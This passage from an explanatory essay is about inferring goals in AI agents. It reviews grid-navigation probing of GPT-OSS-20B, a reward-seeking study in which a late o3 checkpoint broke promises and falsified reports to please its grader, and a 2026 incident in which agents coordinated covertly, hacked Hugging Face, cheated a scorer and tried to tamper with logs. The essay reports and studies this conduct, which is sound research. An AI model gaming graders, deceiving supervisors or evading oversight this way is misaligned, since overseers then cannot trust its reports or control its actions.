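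However, a low score could mean that the model has another goal or that it has no strong goal at all. For example, developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short, which would conflict with measuring blocks carefully. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with a search for goals inside the model. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, a text map of a grid and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, the researchers made ten grids and ran the model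 ten times on each. They counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path.

The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. These changes act like disturbances that don't affect the difficulty. If the model had merely tended to move up and to the right, for example, reflecting the grid would have hurt its performance.

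Arghal and colleagues then added a key. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. In a second set, the key was useless because there was no door, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only 2.8% of its moves in these grids were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. Some would have done so by chance, because often two of the four directions bring the model closer to a given square. A third set had two equally short paths with a key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

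The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal does not always suppress this association. The key is a goal-like object that attracts the model, but collecting it does not seem to be the model's goal. The model left the useless key behind in 83% of runs and reached the goal square in 98.9%. Langosco and colleagues' agent, by contrast, routinely collected keys it did not need. Researchers could test GPT-OSS-20B by putting the key at the end of a side passage. If collecting the key is a goal for the model, it should make the detour, but if the key only biases choices between nearby squares, the model should usually skip it.

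Arghal and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from the model's internal activity. A probe that could combine signals in complex ways correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares, and up to 75.7% in 11 × 11 grids. A simpler linear probe identified 39.1% in those grids. The decoded maps were imprecise, but even in the largest grids they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

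These maps helped explain some of the mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded one. In those cases, the model may have been heading for where its internal representation placed the goal. A test based only on the real grid would count these moves as evidence that the model had no goal.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to shift its apparent position or the goal's. This changed its choice of moves only when they altered all the layers at once, at certain points in the text. Altering single layers at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. We therefore have good evidence that the model holds rough information about the goal's location, and weaker evidence about which internal state directs its moves.

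### Separating two candidate goals

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues find out whether a model follows its users or its grader by changing what it believes about them. They train one copy of the model on documents which state that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy gets documents that state the reverse. They then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare

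R(grader prefers f, user prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, user prefers f)

where R is how often a copy uses style f, for example double quotation marks instead of single ones. A positive difference means that the model follows the grader, and a negative one means that it follows the user. The researchers could replace the user with another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership.

When the preferences are put in the prompt, models often recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward this, so it followed its belief about the graders while appearing to ignore them. Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader does not work either, because a model that aims to please users may infer that users like what the grader likes. This happened in early trials. The researchers therefore made the two preferences conflict, as someone might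 heat one spot with a lamp to learn which of two temperatures a thermostat controls.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority for models trained to please graders or OpenAI's leadership. For the model trained to please users, it gave the right answer on one set of tasks, but on the other three the model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards graders. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the check less convincing.

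They then tested four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The later checkpoints followed the grader more. In documents where users conflicted with leadership, or where either conflicted with a fictional European law, the differences changed much less across checkpoints. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints simply absorbed all the documents better.

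Two tasks tested the model's honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but it could finish the job only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents stated that graders reward finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents reversed those preferences. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

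This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty in these tasks depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The method is not designed to show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. If the method found no difference in a new model, the model might not be seeking reward, or the documents might not have changed its beliefs.

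### Inferring a motive after an incident

Investigators often have to infer a motive from events they did not set up. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* how they worked at OpenAI for six days to form their own view of what the agents had done.

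noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says the investigators concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Stealing the answers would have been an obvious motive, but the order of events fits the investigators' conclusion. In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a universal cheat for the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheated solutions, and even tried to tamper with logs. If they had only wanted solutions, they would have had less reason to work so hard on the scorer. They presumably wanted to understand it so that they could get a good score.

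The agents' written reasoning can help with such an inference, because the agents may state an aim in it that several patterns of behaviour would fit. But it is not reliable enough to use alone. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Højmark and colleagues report that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, and that its reasoning often doesn't match its final action.

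Researchers could test METR's conclusion further by putting similar agents in a sealed copy of the evaluation and giving some of them a full description of the scorer. The description should reduce attempts to break into other systems if the agents want to understand the scorer, but make little difference if they want the answers.

### Limits on inferring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that goals can always be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, cheese right now, or an end to its hunger. Experimenters can swap the cheese for another piece or feed the mouse beforehand, but each experiment rules out only some possibilities. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well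 a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself.

They are right that every measure depends on someone's choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and describe their number as the evidence that a set of variables provides. But once someone has chosen the variables, the score doesn't depend on the experimenter's opinion. A mouse that always goes right scores 0 for cheese when the cheese moves around. Experimenters can also learn something useful without identifying a goal in every detail. If a mouse accepts a different piece of cheese, we know that it was not after the original piece in particular, even if we don't know whether it would accept yoghurt.

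Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are problems for particular formulas. If there is no cheese in the grid, nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets any, so a mouse that searches every corner and one that wanders about both score 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. This is Scheffler's problem about searching for things that don't exist. The natural solution is to observe the same mouse in grids that do contain cheese. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. An experimenter could replace one mouse with a robot that follows a known path, but doing this for hundreds of agents that exchange messages would be much harder.

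Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a system, since different networks may pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that a task can be hard to read from the weights of separately trained networks, but a single network may still contain readable information about its goal. Arghal and colleagues found such information in the activity of GPT-OSS-20B. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations under varying constraints, which is close to testing them with disturbances.

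Another limit comes from an agent's beliefs. Arghal and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Bellot and colleagues that proves bounds on what anyone can learn about an agent's goals from its behaviour. The bounds depend on how far the agent's internal model of the world differs from the real one, and on how far new situations differ from those already observed. For example, a mouse that runs left may want cheese and believe the cheese is on the left, or it may want to avoid cheese and believe the cheese is on the right, and watching it run left more often does not show which.

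Experimenters can reduce this problem by finding out what the system believes or changing those beliefs. Arghal and colleagues tried to read the model's map of the grid, and Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models. A 2016 result by Amin and Singh, cited by Arghal and colleagues, shows that an experimenter who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. But the result assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions, so their behaviour can narrow down the possible goals but may not identify a single one.

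### What an attribution should state

Because of these limits, the claim "this system has a goal" is too vague to test. A well-supported claim should name the variable that the system acts on and its reference value, or a direction such as "as high as possible" if the goal has no fixed reference. It should also give the range of disturbances over which the claim holds and the evidence for it. For an AI agent, it should specify the model, harness and tools, since changing any of them may change the result.

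| | Thermostat beside a lamp | GPT-OSS-20B in a grid | Late o3 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Temperature at the sensor | Distance from the goal square | The score it expects from the grader |
| Reference | 20 °C | Zero | As high as possible |
| Disturbances | Frost and open windows, within the heater's power | Rotated and reflected grids up to 15 × 15, and a locked door | Opposite beliefs about the grader, in short coding tasks and two tests of honesty |
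| Evidence | The heater runs for longer when a window is open, and a misleading sensor makes the room too cold | Equal performance on changed grids, and moves that mostly fit the decoded maps | It broke a promise 87% or 9% of the time, depending on the belief |

The evidence is strongest for the thermostat, because anyone can repeat the disturbances and inspect the whole mechanism. The entry for o3 relies more on inference, because Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards but did not measure the score it expected.

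The developer with the website might be able to say that, with its present harness, the agent reduces the number of failing tests to zero even when a library breaks or a file goes missing. This would not show that the agent is trying to produce a working website. To show that, the developer would need to break the website in ways that no test detects, make sure the agent can see the faults, and find that it usually repairs them.
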